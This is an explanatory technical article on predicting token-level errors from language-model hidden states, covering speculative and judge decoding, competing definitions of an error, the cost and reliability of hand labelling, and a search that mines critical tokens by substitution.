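# Predicting token-level errors from a language model's hidden states, and the work of labelling them

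## Hidden states, draft tokens and what counts as an error

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Most tokens could be different without harm. A model working through a sum can write "thus" or "so" and reach the same result, but if it writes 38 where the sum comes to 36, its final answer will probably be wrong. Token-level error prediction is the attempt to detect harmful tokens as they appear, using a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Engineers use such classifiers to speed up generation. In judge decoding, the classifier determines which of a small model's tokens a large model can keep. Researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods, use nearly the same classifiers to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing.

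### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at that token's position. In Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, this vector has 16,384 entries. The model turns the last layer's vector into a probability for every possible next token, but the vector also carries other information, including some about whether the text so far is true.

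A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual kind is linear:

$$P(\text{error}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that tokens labelled as errors score high and the rest score low. *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2025) trained such a probe for Llama-3.1-405B. It has about 16,400 parameters, so it adds almost nothing to the running time. A probe this simple learns whatever distinction the labels make, which may not be the one its user wants.

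Errors are rare, so accuracy is nearly useless as a score. In Bachmann and colleagues' hand-labelled data, correct tokens outnumber mistaken ones about twenty to one, so a probe that labelled every token correct would be about 95% accurate without catching any errors. Most work therefore reports AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen non-error. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.87 for a linear probe that separates invented entities from real ones in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 on the same task.

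AUROC describes a ranking, but a working system needs a threshold above which it flags a token. Recall is the share of real errors above that threshold. To test the program that labels their training data, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The program found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed. *AutoJudge* (Garipov, Velikonivtsev and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold that catches at least 90% of the tokens that matter. A probe with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 tokens in 1,000 are errors, and the threshold gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. The probe then flags 45 errors and 95 correct tokens, so about two flags in three are wrong.

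### One cycle of speculative decoding

In an invented example, a small model is asked how many pencils Tom has left if he starts with 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 6. The correct answer is 30, but the model writes "3 x 12 = 38, so 32 are left".

In speculative decoding, a large model checks draft tokens before anyone sees them. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). Both papers build on the fact that a large model spends most of its generation time moving its parameters through memory, so scoring a handful of tokens in parallel takes about as long as generating one.

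One cycle goes as follows. The small model, known as the draft model, writes several tokens in the ordinary way. The large model, the target model, then processes all of them in one pass, which yields its own probability for each draft token. Write $q$ for the probability that the draft model gave a token and $p$ for the probability under the target model (Chen and colleagues use the two letters the other way round). Going from left to right, the algorithm accepts each token with probability

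$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right).$$

The algorithm always accepts a draft token if the target model's probability for it, $p$, is at least as high as the draft model's, $q$. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability $p/q$. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to $\max(0, p - q)$. If it accepts every draft token, it also draws one extra token from the target model, which *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the bonus token. A cycle with $\gamma$ draft tokens therefore yields between 1 and $\gamma + 1$ tokens for one pass of the target model.

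The replacement step makes the output follow the target model's distribution exactly. A token $x$ is drafted and accepted with probability $q(x) \cdot \min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, which equals $\min(p(x), q(x))$. The replacement draw adds the remaining $p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$, so the total probability of $x$ is $p(x)$. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speed-up on an 11-billion-parameter model, with no change in its output.

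But the rule tests whether a draft token is likely under the target model, not whether it is correct. Suppose the target model would open its answer to the pencil problem with "Tom" 70% of the time and with "3" 20% of the time, while the draft model gives "3" a probability of 80%. The draft begins "3 x 12", which is a correct opening, but the rule accepts "3" with probability 0.2/0.8, so three times in four it rejects the token and discards the rest of the draft. If the target model decodes greedily, always taking its most likely token, $p$ is 1 for "Tom" and 0 for everything else, so "3" is always rejected. The wrong product 38 is always rejected for the same reason. Both are mismatches, positions where the two models' most likely tokens differ, and the standard rule cannot tell them apart. *JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "6+1=7" failing because the target model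 would have written "6 plus 1 equals 7"; *SelfJudge* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives "It's" against "It is".

These small losses compound. If each token passes with an average probability $\alpha$, and the positions are independent, Leviathan and colleagues show that a cycle produces on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a draft of 5 tokens gives 3.7 per cycle and a draft of 25 gives only 5.0. Nearly all the extra drafting goes to waste, and the way to gain from long drafts is to reject less.

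Bachmann and colleagues tested how much of the rejected text was good. They gave Llama-3.1-405B complete answers written by GPT-4o, a strong model from OpenAI, and found that under greedy decoding it accepted about two tokens on average before its first rejection. It also rejected many tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries. When they reversed the usual roles, so that the 405-billion-parameter model drafted and the 8-billion-parameter version checked, the number of accepted tokens fell slightly, although the drafts were better. GPT-4o comes from another developer and words its answers differently, so a rule that tests for sameness ought to reject them. The experiments show that the acceptance rate has little to do with quality.

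### Accepting more: the top-K rule and the judge

The simplest remedy is the top-K rule, which needs no training and accepts a draft token if the token is among the target model's K most likely at that position. Setting K to 1 gives ordinary greedy speculative decoding, while setting it to the vocabulary size accepts every token, so the draft model alone determines the output. Bachmann et al. and Garipov et al. both use the rule as a baseline, since labelling data to train a probe is only worthwhile if the probe beats it.

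In the pencil problem, K = 2 prevents the opening "3", the target model's second choice, from being rejected. But the rule also accepts the second choice at positions where only one token is right. After "3 x 12 =", the second most likely number is wrong, and if it happens to be 38, the rule accepts 38. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) analyses a family of such rules, which accept any token from an allowed set. It shows mathematically that the output follows the draft model's probabilities within that set, so the target model only determines which tokens are allowed.

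Judge decoding replaces the ranking with a probe, or judge head. Let $j$ be 1 if the probe deems the draft token acceptable and 0 if it does not. For a token that the draft model rates higher than the target model does, the same 2026 review writes the acceptance probability as

$$\frac{p}{q} + \left(1 - \frac{p}{q}\right) j.$$

When $j = 0$, this is the standard rule, and when $j = 1$, the token is always accepted. So the probe can only add acceptances, for tokens that the standard rule might have rejected.

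A probe also has information that the top-K rule lacks, because it reads the hidden state computed *after* the target model has processed the draft token, while the rule uses the model's prediction from *before* that step. Bachmann and colleagues motivate this with examples. In one, they forced Llama-3.1-405B to begin an answer with the statement that the capital of France is Berlin, and the model went on "... just kidding, it's actually Paris". If the model's next words correct the mistake, the hidden state that produces those words should already contain some trace of the mistake. The examples are a handful of selected cases, so they make the idea plausible but don't show how often it holds.

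### Whose text the model reads

In judge decoding, the target model reads tokens that a different and usually weaker model wrote, while in much of the research on hallucination, a model reads its own output. The probes can have the same form, but the problems differ in difficulty. A large model checking a small one would often have written the right token itself. A model that has just produced a false date gave that date a fair probability, and its hidden state may contain little sign of the error.

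A verdict also has different consequences in the two settings. When a probe on a model's own output flags an error, the system can warn the user or decline to answer. In judge decoding, the dangerous verdict is "acceptable", because the system then keeps a token that the target model would otherwise have replaced.

Bachmann et al., Garipov et al., Yoon et al. and Sun et al. all study draft tokens. Their work provides the results on labelling reasoning errors by hand, on mining labels from changed answers and on accepted tokens per cycle, as well as the unsuccessful attempt to recreate the hand-labelled probe. The entity probes of Obeso et al. are applied to a model's own output. Subhnil, Belkhiter et al. (2026) also study a model's own output in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They examine long chains of reasoning by two Qwen3 models and find that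 no single probe located the failing step better than a rule based only on the length of the text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is also about a model's own output, but its probe reads only the last token of a finished chain and predicts whether the final answer is wrong. Because that label applies to the whole response, a good score is weak evidence that a probe can locate the wrong token.

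The two settings overlap. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model can detect hallucinations in text by other models, and Bachmann and colleagues included Llama-3.1-405B's own answers in the data for that model's judge. Still, a result from one setting needs to be tested in the other before anyone relies on it there.

### Definitions of a token error

To train any of these probes, somebody has to decide which tokens are errors, and researchers have decided this in quite different ways. Here is how the main definitions label the two numbers in "3 x 12 = 38, so 32 are left", treating each number as one token:

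| Definition of an error | "38" | "32" |
|---|---|---|
| False in context, judged against the problem | error | error |
| False in context, judged against the preceding step | error | correct |
| First error | error | no label |
| Every token of the faulty span | error | error, together with "so", "are" and "left" |
| Changes the answer when replaced alone | harmless if the target model corrects it, otherwise critical | never comes up |
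| Changes the answer in combination | as above, but a later token may become critical instead | never comes up |
| Ends the chance of recovery | no error if the model often recovers from it | error if the model never recovers after it |
| Changes the meaning | error | never comes up |

Defining an error as something false in context leaves the status of 32 unclear. The number 38 is false on any reading, but 32 is wrong as the number of pencils Tom has left and right as the result of 38 minus 6. Instructions for grading mathematical reasoning step by step differ on such cases. The prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025) counts a step as incorrect if it rests on earlier errors, which makes 32 an error. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) restricts the grader to the transition from the previous step, which makes 32 correct. A third prompt, in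 *OPV* (2025), treats a step as correct if the solution properly revises it later. Under that rule, even 38 would count as correct if the response had continued "no, 3 x 12 is 36, so 30 are left".

One solution is to stop labelling at the first error. The task in *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, is to identify only the earliest mistake. The correctness of later steps is treated as ambiguous, since a derivation from a wrong premise can make sense and still be on the wrong path. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had already used this rule in the second phase of its labelling, when labellers stopped at the first bad step. The rule gives 38 a clear label but leaves 32 unlabelled. It is probably the cleanest of the definitions for a human labeller. But both papers label steps, each a line or more of reasoning, so someone must still decide which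 token in the step is the error. This is easy for a wrong product and much harder for a badly chosen method.

Span labels mark a whole stretch of text. Obeso and colleagues give every token the label of the entity that contains it, though they note that in "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. For judge decoding, Bachmann and colleagues label the tokens of a wrong answer as positive up to the point of the mistake, and "every mistaken token as negative". That phrase doesn't specify where the mistaken stretch ends, and two later papers interpret it differently. Sun and colleagues take it to cover everything after the error. In their example, an answer goes wrong at the word "Portugal", and every later token counts as critical although only "Portugal" and "Poland" change the reasoning. Garipov and colleagues describe the mistake as the *first* mismatching token that led the draft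 model away from the original answer.

On the wide reading, the harmless words "so", "are" and "left" in the pencil response become training examples of errors. A probe trained on them may learn to detect that something has already gone wrong, rather than that the current token is wrong. In judge decoding this may matter less than Sun and colleagues suggest, because the algorithm discards everything after a rejected token. If it rejects 38, it never uses the later verdicts. In a monitor that highlights errors in a model's own text, such a probe would produce many false alarms.

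Garipov and colleagues label a token by whether it changes the final answer, rather than by whether it is true. The simplest version of their method starts from the target model's own response, "3 x 12 = 36, so 30 are left", replaces one mismatched token with the draft model's choice, lets the target model finish, and compares the final answers. If 38 replaces 36 and the target model continues "so 32 are left", the answer has changed and 38 is a critical token. If it continues "wait, 3 x 12 is 36, so 30 are left", the answer is the same and 38 counts as harmless, even though it is false. That label is sensible for someone who only wants the right answer quickly, but a reader who has to look at the text may disagree with it.

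This procedure is unlikely to test the number 32, because a draft model shown "36, so" has the correct figure and will most likely write 30, which leaves no mismatch to test. A label for 32 would not often be needed in use either. Once 38 has gone uncorrected, the target model will probably also favour 32 as the next number, and the standard rule will accept it.

Replacing tokens one at a time, however, underestimates how many tokens matter, because a strong target model repairs most single errors. With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 1-billion-parameter draft model, Garipov and colleagues found that this method labelled fewer than 1% of tokens as important. But in use, the algorithm accepts many draft tokens in the same response, and uncorrected errors accumulate until the answer is wrong. Their search therefore keeps each harmless draft token in place before testing the next, so that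 each token is judged in combination with the replacements already made.

In the pencil problem, this can lead the search to label the false product harmless and an ordinary connecting word critical. Suppose the target model corrects 38 when left to continue on its own. The search then labels 38 harmless and keeps it, and the running response becomes "3 x 12 = 38, wait, 3 x 12 is 36, so 30 are left". The next mismatch is at "wait", where the draft model would have written "so". With "so" in place, the target model no longer corrects the product and ends with 32. The search therefore labels "so" critical. This correctly identifies what the algorithm must not accept, since rejecting "so" saves the answer. But a probe trained on such labels is not learning to recognise falsehood as a person would understand it.

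Both versions depend on how the target model continues. With random sampling, it may correct 38 on one run and not on the next, and Sun and colleagues report that only 25.4% of tokens kept a consistent label across four trials. Subhnil and colleagues address this by sampling several continuations from successive points in a wrong solution and estimating the chance of still reaching the right answer. The failing step is the first one from which that chance is 10% or less and stays there for the rest of the solution. Suppose a model recovers from 38 in four continuations out of ten, and from "38, so 32" in none. The failing token would then be 32, although it follows correctly from what precedes it. Their steps are at least 400 tokens long, so the whole pencil response would fit inside one. Some wrong solutions have no failing step because the model still had a chance of reaching the right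 answer at every point they tested.

Any definition that compares answers needs answers that can be compared, which suits arithmetic and leaves out summaries and most conversation. Yoon and colleagues use a change of meaning instead. They take the target model's response, swap in the draft token $z$ for the original token $y$, and hold the rest of the text fixed. The score is

$$s = \log \frac{P(z \mid \text{before})}{P(y \mid \text{before})} + \log \frac{P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, z)}{P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, y)},$$

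with all probabilities taken from the target model. The token is acceptable if $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Some invented figures show how it behaves. Let the target model give 36 a probability of 0.95 and 38 a probability of 0.01, and let "so 30 are left" have a probability of 0.6 after 36 and 0.03 after 38. The two terms are then −4.6 and −3.0, for a score of −7.6. Replacing "so" with "thus" might cost 0.5 on the first term and next to nothing on the second. Because the continuation is fixed, the target model gets no opportunity to correct itself, and 38 is an error however good the model is at repairs. The weakness is that likelihood stands in for meaning. An unusual but accurate wording also scores low on the first term, and that is the very kind of token that judge decoding is supposed to rescue.

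Human labellers face the same choice of definition, and the two groups who labelled tokens by hand for judge decoding described the task differently. Bachmann and colleagues marked the location of the mistake in a wrong answer. Garipov and colleagues, who made a smaller hand-labelled set for comparison, marked a token as incorrect if accepting it would lead to a wrong final answer. Under either description, 38 in the pencil response is an error. A false remark that isn't used in the calculation, such as that pencils contain lead, would be an error only under the first.

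## Labelling errors by hand

The two groups who labelled tokens by hand for judge decoding did the work themselves instead of hiring annotators. Bachmann and colleagues named their dataset TokenCourt. Garipov and colleagues later labelled a smaller set to compare with mined labels.

### Building TokenCourt

Bachmann and colleagues started by collecting questions. They wrote some themselves and took the rest from two public collections, Alpaca (instructions for training chat assistants) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions from school exams). They filtered both collections heavily and ignored the answers that came with them.

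They then had several models answer the questions, including Mistral-Large-2 and the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, so that each question had one correct answer and one wrong one. If all the correct answers had come from the target model, the training data would not have distinguished correct answers from answers worded as the target model would word them. The probe could then have learned to detect familiar wording, which standard speculative decoding already tests for.

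Next, the researchers reviewed and corrected all the answers, and marked exactly where the error was in each wrong one. They had tried using language models for the marking, but found them too imprecise. They don't explain how they corrected wrong answers. They may have removed extra mistakes to leave only one, which would make the marking much easier. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warns that artificially induced hallucinations can differ substantially from the ones models produce unprompted, and reasoning errors that a researcher has edited could differ from natural ones too.

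The last step was to turn the marks into token labels. A token was positive if it belonged to a correct answer or came before the mistake in a wrong one, and negative if it was part of the mistake. If each number, word and sign counts as one token, the correct answer to the pencil problem, "3 x 12 = 36, so 30 are left", has ten positive tokens. The wrong answer "3 x 12 = 38, so 32 are left" has four positive tokens and then a negative one, 38. The labels of the other five tokens depend on where the mistaken stretch ends.

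The result was 500 sets, each containing a question, a correct answer and a wrong answer. Bachmann and colleagues trained on about 30,000 tokens, with roughly 20 positive tokens for each negative one. If those tokens cover all 1,000 answers, the average answer is about 30 tokens long, or a sentence or two. A worked solution to a maths problem is usually several times longer, so finding the error in it takes more reading.

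### The AutoJudge hand labels

Neither TokenCourt nor its code is public, so Garipov and colleagues recreated the procedure from the published description. They did not know which questions the original used, so they picked 167 varied and difficult ones by hand, 25 from the harder part of ARC and 142 from Alpaca, with the Alpaca questions split evenly between mathematical reasoning and programming. Three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered every question, giving 501 responses. They ran these responses through the 8-billion-parameter model to get the hidden states and labelled each token as correct or incorrect. This took about 8 to 10 hours.

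The recreation has about half as many responses as TokenCourt, all from one family of models. Garipov and colleagues don't describe correcting the responses or pairing correct answers with wrong ones, so the number of errors depended on how often the three models failed. They also don't report how many tokens they marked as incorrect. If the models answered most questions correctly, the set may contain far fewer errors than TokenCourt.

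Their instruction to mark the tokens that would lead to a wrong final answer was also harder to follow, because annotators had to predict what would happen after the error. An annotator can see that "3 x 12 = 38" is wrong, but cannot know without running the target model whether it would go on to correct the mistake.

Marking every falsehood and marking only the falsehoods that spoil the answer should give similar labels on easy problems but quite different labels on hard mathematics, where a large share of false steps leave the final answer correct. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the annotators for *ProcessBench* found an error in only 3.5% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

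### The cost in hours

Labelling 501 responses in 8 to 10 hours works out to 58 to 72 seconds per response. At that speed, labelling one response to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems would take 120 to 150 hours, or three to four weeks of full-time work. Labelling three responses to each, as in the AutoJudge set, would take 360 to 450 hours. At the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid their annotators, labelling one response per problem would cost $3,000 to $3,750.

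Bachmann and colleagues report that training the probe took less than 1.5 hours, but they don't say how long the labelling took. At one minute per answer, marking 1,000 answers would take about 17 hours. The real total was probably higher, because writing questions and correcting answers take longer than marking errors.

These sums are not enormous, and Sun and colleagues overstate the cost, at least for simple material, when they call hand labelling "prohibitively expensive". Nobody has shown that a probe needs a label for every GSM8K problem; TokenCourt has only 500 questions. Hand labels can also be reused when the target model changes, because they attach to the text. Researchers can run the same labelled answers through a new model and train a new probe on its hidden states. Bachmann and colleagues trained judge heads for both the 70-billion and the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The method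 becomes expensive when the task changes because, as Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge, maintaining quality on new tasks requires careful annotation of similar data.

Labelling by hand becomes much more expensive when the task needs an expert. To mark the wrong token in an answer, an annotator has to know or work out what the right one would have been. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. They only had to find errors in finished solutions, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, which reduced their speed and the quality of their labels. The team eventually gave them reference solutions. Garipov and colleagues expect labelling to be costly in domains such as medicine and law, where there is often no reference solution. They also expect more human errors in complex proofs and software engineering.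 If a doctor needed ten minutes instead of one to check an answer, checking 7,473 answers would mean paying a doctor for about 1,250 hours.

Researchers can reduce the work by choosing carefully what to label. Niu and colleagues restricted their question-answering material to everyday topics, explicitly to make the annotators' work easier, but this doesn't help anyone who needs labels in a difficult field. *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes a more useful approach. Its dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The researchers mainly showed their labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current automatic grader rated highly, since the grader must have missed at least one error in each. In a simulation with a large model in place of the human labellers, they estimated that this selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. A judge-decoding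 team could do the same by labelling the wrong answers that its current probe accepts. The same gain would cut the 120 to 150 hours to around 50, though it may well differ for tokens.

### Would a second person mark the same token?

One minute per response may be too fast for reliable labels. The usual check is to have two people label the same material independently and compare their labels. Neither Bachmann et al. nor Garipov et al. report such a comparison or mention two people labelling the same answer. Garipov et al. suspect that annotators treat borderline cases inconsistently and make mistakes when labelling hundreds of responses.

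With errors this rare, percentage agreement is as poor a measure for annotators as accuracy is for a probe. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 tokens out of 1,000 as errors, and 25 of these are the same tokens. They disagree on 50 tokens and agree on 950, so their agreement is 95%, although each of them confirms only half of the errors the other found. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

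$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if both annotators had placed the same number of marks at random. In the example, $p_e$ is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to disagreement:

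$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike kappa, it works for any number of annotators, and for data in which some labels are missing. A common rule of thumb is that values above 0.8 are reliable and values below about 0.67 are too low to build on.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. In a test for *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how AI agents perform on reasoning problems, two people decided which of 17 kinds of error occurred in recorded runs. They agreed on 86.8% of 714 decisions, but kappa was only 0.472. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about three quarters of the decisions.

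Three projects measured agreement on tasks close to token labelling. For *RAGTruth*, Niu and colleagues had two annotators mark the hallucinated passages in each response, and added a third review if the two differed considerably. For *How2Everything* (2026), annotators listed the critical failures in 200 sets of how-to instructions. For *ProcessBench*, three annotators looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution, and the team added a fourth and a fifth if the first three did not all agree.

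| Material | Agreement on whether there is an error | Agreement on where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated passages (Niu and colleagues) | 91.8% | 78.8% |
| How-to instructions (*How2Everything*) | α = 0.593 | α = 0.307 (first failure) |
| Grade-school maths, GSM8K (*ProcessBench*) | first three unanimous on 95.9% of correct solutions | first three unanimous on 66.7% of faulty solutions |
| Olympiad maths, Omni-MATH (*ProcessBench*) | first three unanimous on 80.1% of correct solutions | first three unanimous on 47.8% of faulty solutions |

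In every row, people agree more on whether there is an error than on where it is, which is what a token label marks. The figures for *ProcessBench* overstate the agreement because they leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded when no three of the five annotators gave the same verdict. Garipov and colleagues seem to have kept everything, since 167 questions with three responses each make exactly 501.

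Labelling smaller units gives annotators more chances to disagree. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) studied questions that require combining several facts, and its annotators judged the reasoning one step at a time. Their raw agreement on the yes-or-no judgements ranged from 95.0% to 99.9%, with alphas from 0.726 to 0.990, which is good for this kind of work. Yet they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the responses. The effect could be stronger with tokens. If two annotators agreed on 99% of tokens and their disagreements fell independently, they would differ somewhere in 26% of 30-token answers and 87% of 200-token answers. Real disagreements cluster around a few difficult places, so the true shares would be lower.

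Some of these disagreements would be harmless. If one annotator marks "38" and another marks "= 38", a strict comparison counts a mismatch, but training on either label would probably produce much the same probe. For *MR-Align* (2025), two doctoral students labelled reasoning steps by the strategy each step used. Their kappa was 0.508 when only identical labels counted as agreement and 0.832 when compatible ones counted too. One student took about 9 hours and the other about 12, so an estimate based on a single group of annotators, like the minute per response above, could easily be off by a third.

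Better instructions help. Alpha was 0.273 in the pilot rounds for *How2Everything*, and the team refined its guidelines before collecting the final labels. The labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* could also mark a step as neutral if it was subtly misleading or a poor but technically valid idea, which let the researchers decide later how to treat such cases. Both hand-labelled token datasets allow only correct or incorrect. Even with clear instructions, two projects can each label consistently and still put the first error in different places. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a model to check proofs, labels the first step that lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. The *LeanPRM* researchers think this difference accounts for most of their model's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, but they have not tested this.

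Checking labels as thoroughly as *ProcessBench* did would change the estimate of labelling time. A team would need more than 500 hours to end up with 7,473 labelled responses if it discarded 30% and had at least three annotators label each one, even if each annotator spent only a minute per response. For a more basic check, a second person could relabel 100 of the AutoJudge responses in about two hours, and the resulting kappa would be the first evidence of how reliable such labels are.

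Sun and colleagues found mined labels unstable by repeating the mining, but nobody has reported repeating the hand labelling. It is therefore hard to accept their view that hand labels are at least "stable". A hand label stays the same once written down, but another person might have written a different one.

### What annotators know, and where an error ends

Sun and colleagues make two further objections to hand labels. One is that annotators judge a token by what they know or can look up, while the probe can only use information the target model has. Suppose a draft dates an obscure treaty to 1847, and an annotator looks it up and marks the date as an error because the year was 1851. If the target model never learned the date, its hidden state at "1847" may look like its state at any other plausible year, leaving the probe no difference to detect even though the label is correct. In a dataset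 with so few negative tokens, several such labels could lead the probe to pick up accidental features of the examples.

The objection also applies to the reverse case, where a token is true but the model assigns it a low probability, though it is much weaker there. Judge decoding is meant to accept correct tokens that the target model would not have generated, so "acceptable" is the right label for them, even if it is hard to learn.

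The harm from the mismatch depends on the material. A model with 405 billion parameters can probably answer most ARC and Alpaca questions correctly. Where it can't, it might well have written a wrong date itself, so accepting the draft model's wrong date loses little compared with running the target model alone. The problem is likely to be worst in the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-405B itself contributed to TokenCourt, since that model had already answered those questions incorrectly. The objection has more force for a probe that monitors a model's own output than for judge decoding, because such a probe always faces this difficulty. Sun and colleagues argue the point from principle and do not estimate how many labels it affects.

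Their other objection is that the one or two tokens that caused an error are lost among the negatives that follow. This depends on their wide reading of the span labels, which has some support. Sun and colleagues adapted their "Portugal" example from Bachmann et al., and other researchers have labelled whole steps the same way. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators identified the first step with a significant error, and every step after it counted as incorrect. But Bachmann and colleagues wrote only about mistaken tokens, and a correct word that follows a mistake is not obviously one of them.

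The published numbers allow a rough test of whether the researchers marked every token after an error as negative. With 20 positive tokens for each negative one, about 1,430 of the 30,000 tokens are negative, or just under three for each of the 500 wrong answers. If the researchers had marked everything after the error, and errors fell on average halfway through a 30-token answer, each wrong answer would contribute about 15 negatives. The total would then be 7,500, and the ratio would be 3 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

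So either the negative labels cover little more than the mistaken words, or the mistakes come in roughly the last tenth of the answers. Mistakes could come that late, since a short reply to a multiple-choice question may end with the wrong option, and the researchers could have cut answers off soon after the mistake. But errors tend to come earlier in ordinary model-written solutions. Many of the errors that the *ProcessBench* annotators found in faulty solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, were in the first four steps, and these solutions averaged nearly seven steps. The ratio therefore counts against the claim that TokenCourt contains many long stretches of text wrongly labelled as mistaken.

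Short stretches can still contain many wrong labels. If only one of the three negative tokens in a typical wrong answer caused the error, two thirds of all the negatives are harmless tokens mislabelled as errors. Those labels would matter because Bachmann and colleagues gave negative examples extra weight in training. But a name or a long number often takes up two or three tokens, all of which belong to the error. The ratio is compatible with both possibilities, and outsiders cannot check which is closer to the truth because TokenCourt is unpublished.

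## Finding critical tokens by replacing them and checking the answer

Garipov and colleagues replaced the annotator with a search that puts draft tokens into the target model's response and checks whether the final answer changes. The search requires a way to tell whether two final answers are the same, but it doesn't require the correct answers.

### The search, step by step

The method, Algorithm 1 in their paper, works through one problem at a time. With greedy decoding it goes like this:

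1. The target model writes a full response, and the program extracts the final answer. For a maths problem this is the number after "the final answer is", and for a programming task it is the outcome of running the tests. This answer remains the reference throughout the search.
2. The draft model reads the prompt and the response in one pass, which gives its own most likely token at every position. The program lists the mismatches.
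3. The program puts the draft model's token at the earliest mismatch, deletes everything after it, and has the target model write the rest.
4. It extracts the new answer and compares it with the reference. The answers 1.5 and 3/2 count as the same, and so do two programs that differ only in their variable names.
5. If the answers agree, the program labels the draft token harmless and keeps the new response. The wording after the replacement may have changed, so the draft model reads the response again and the program makes a new list of mismatches.
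6. If the answers differ, the program labels the draft token critical and goes back to the previous response.
7. It moves on to the next mismatch to the right and stops when there are none left.

Suppose the target model answers the pencil problem with "Tom has 3 x 12 = 36 pencils, so 36 - 6 = 30 are left". The draft model would have written "starts" instead of "has", 38 instead of the first 36, and "remain" instead of "are".

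| Replacement | How the target model continues | Answer | Label | Response kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "has" by "starts" | "with 3 x 12 = 36 pencils, so 36 - 6 = 30 are left" | 30 | harmless | new |
| first "36" by "38" | "pencils, so 38 - 6 = 32 are left" | 32 | critical | old |
| "are" by "remain" | ends the sentence | 30 | harmless | new |

The search ends with "Tom starts with 3 x 12 = 36 pencils, so 36 - 6 = 30 remain". This is the draft model's text with one number corrected, and judge decoding with a perfect probe would produce the same text. A similar real case comes from a GSM8K problem about how many legs two dogs and a chicken have. The target model writes that the dogs "have 4 legs each". The search labelled the draft model's "2" critical as a replacement for "4", and "times" harmless as a replacement for the multiplication sign.

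The reference answer comes from the target model, so it can be wrong. In *Revisiting Judge Decoding from First Principles via Training-Free Distributional Divergence*, the current version of the JuDi paper, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K at 82.5%. On the problems it gets wrong, a draft token that leads to the *right* answer counts as critical. These problems may also supply more than their share of critical labels, because a small change of wording can change an uncertain model's answer from one wrong number to another. These labels are fine for preserving the target model's behaviour, mistakes included, but someone who cares about correct answers could leave those problems out, since GSM8K comes with solutions.

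### Why the search combines replacements

Algorithm 1 tests the replacements in combination. Testing each mismatch separately, always starting from the original response, is simpler and allows all the tests to run at once. However, that method labelled fewer than 1% of tokens critical, because a strong target model repairs most single errors.

Ideally, the search would find the smallest set of mismatches at which the target model must use its own token to preserve the answer. Finding that set exactly would require trying every combination. A problem with 17 mismatches, about the average on GSM8K, has 2^17, or 131,072, combinations, even without accounting for how each replacement changes the mismatches that follow. Algorithm 1 instead tests each mismatch once, in reading order, so it needs about 17 continuations.

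This shortcut doesn't always find the smallest set of critical tokens. If the search accepts a muddled opening sentence because the target model can still reach the right answer from it, three later tokens might become critical that would have been harmless after a clear opening. Garipov and colleagues also considered searching in the other direction, starting from the draft model's response and substituting target tokens until the answer is correct. They chose to start from the target model's response because it is easier to simplify a solution that works than to fix one that doesn't.

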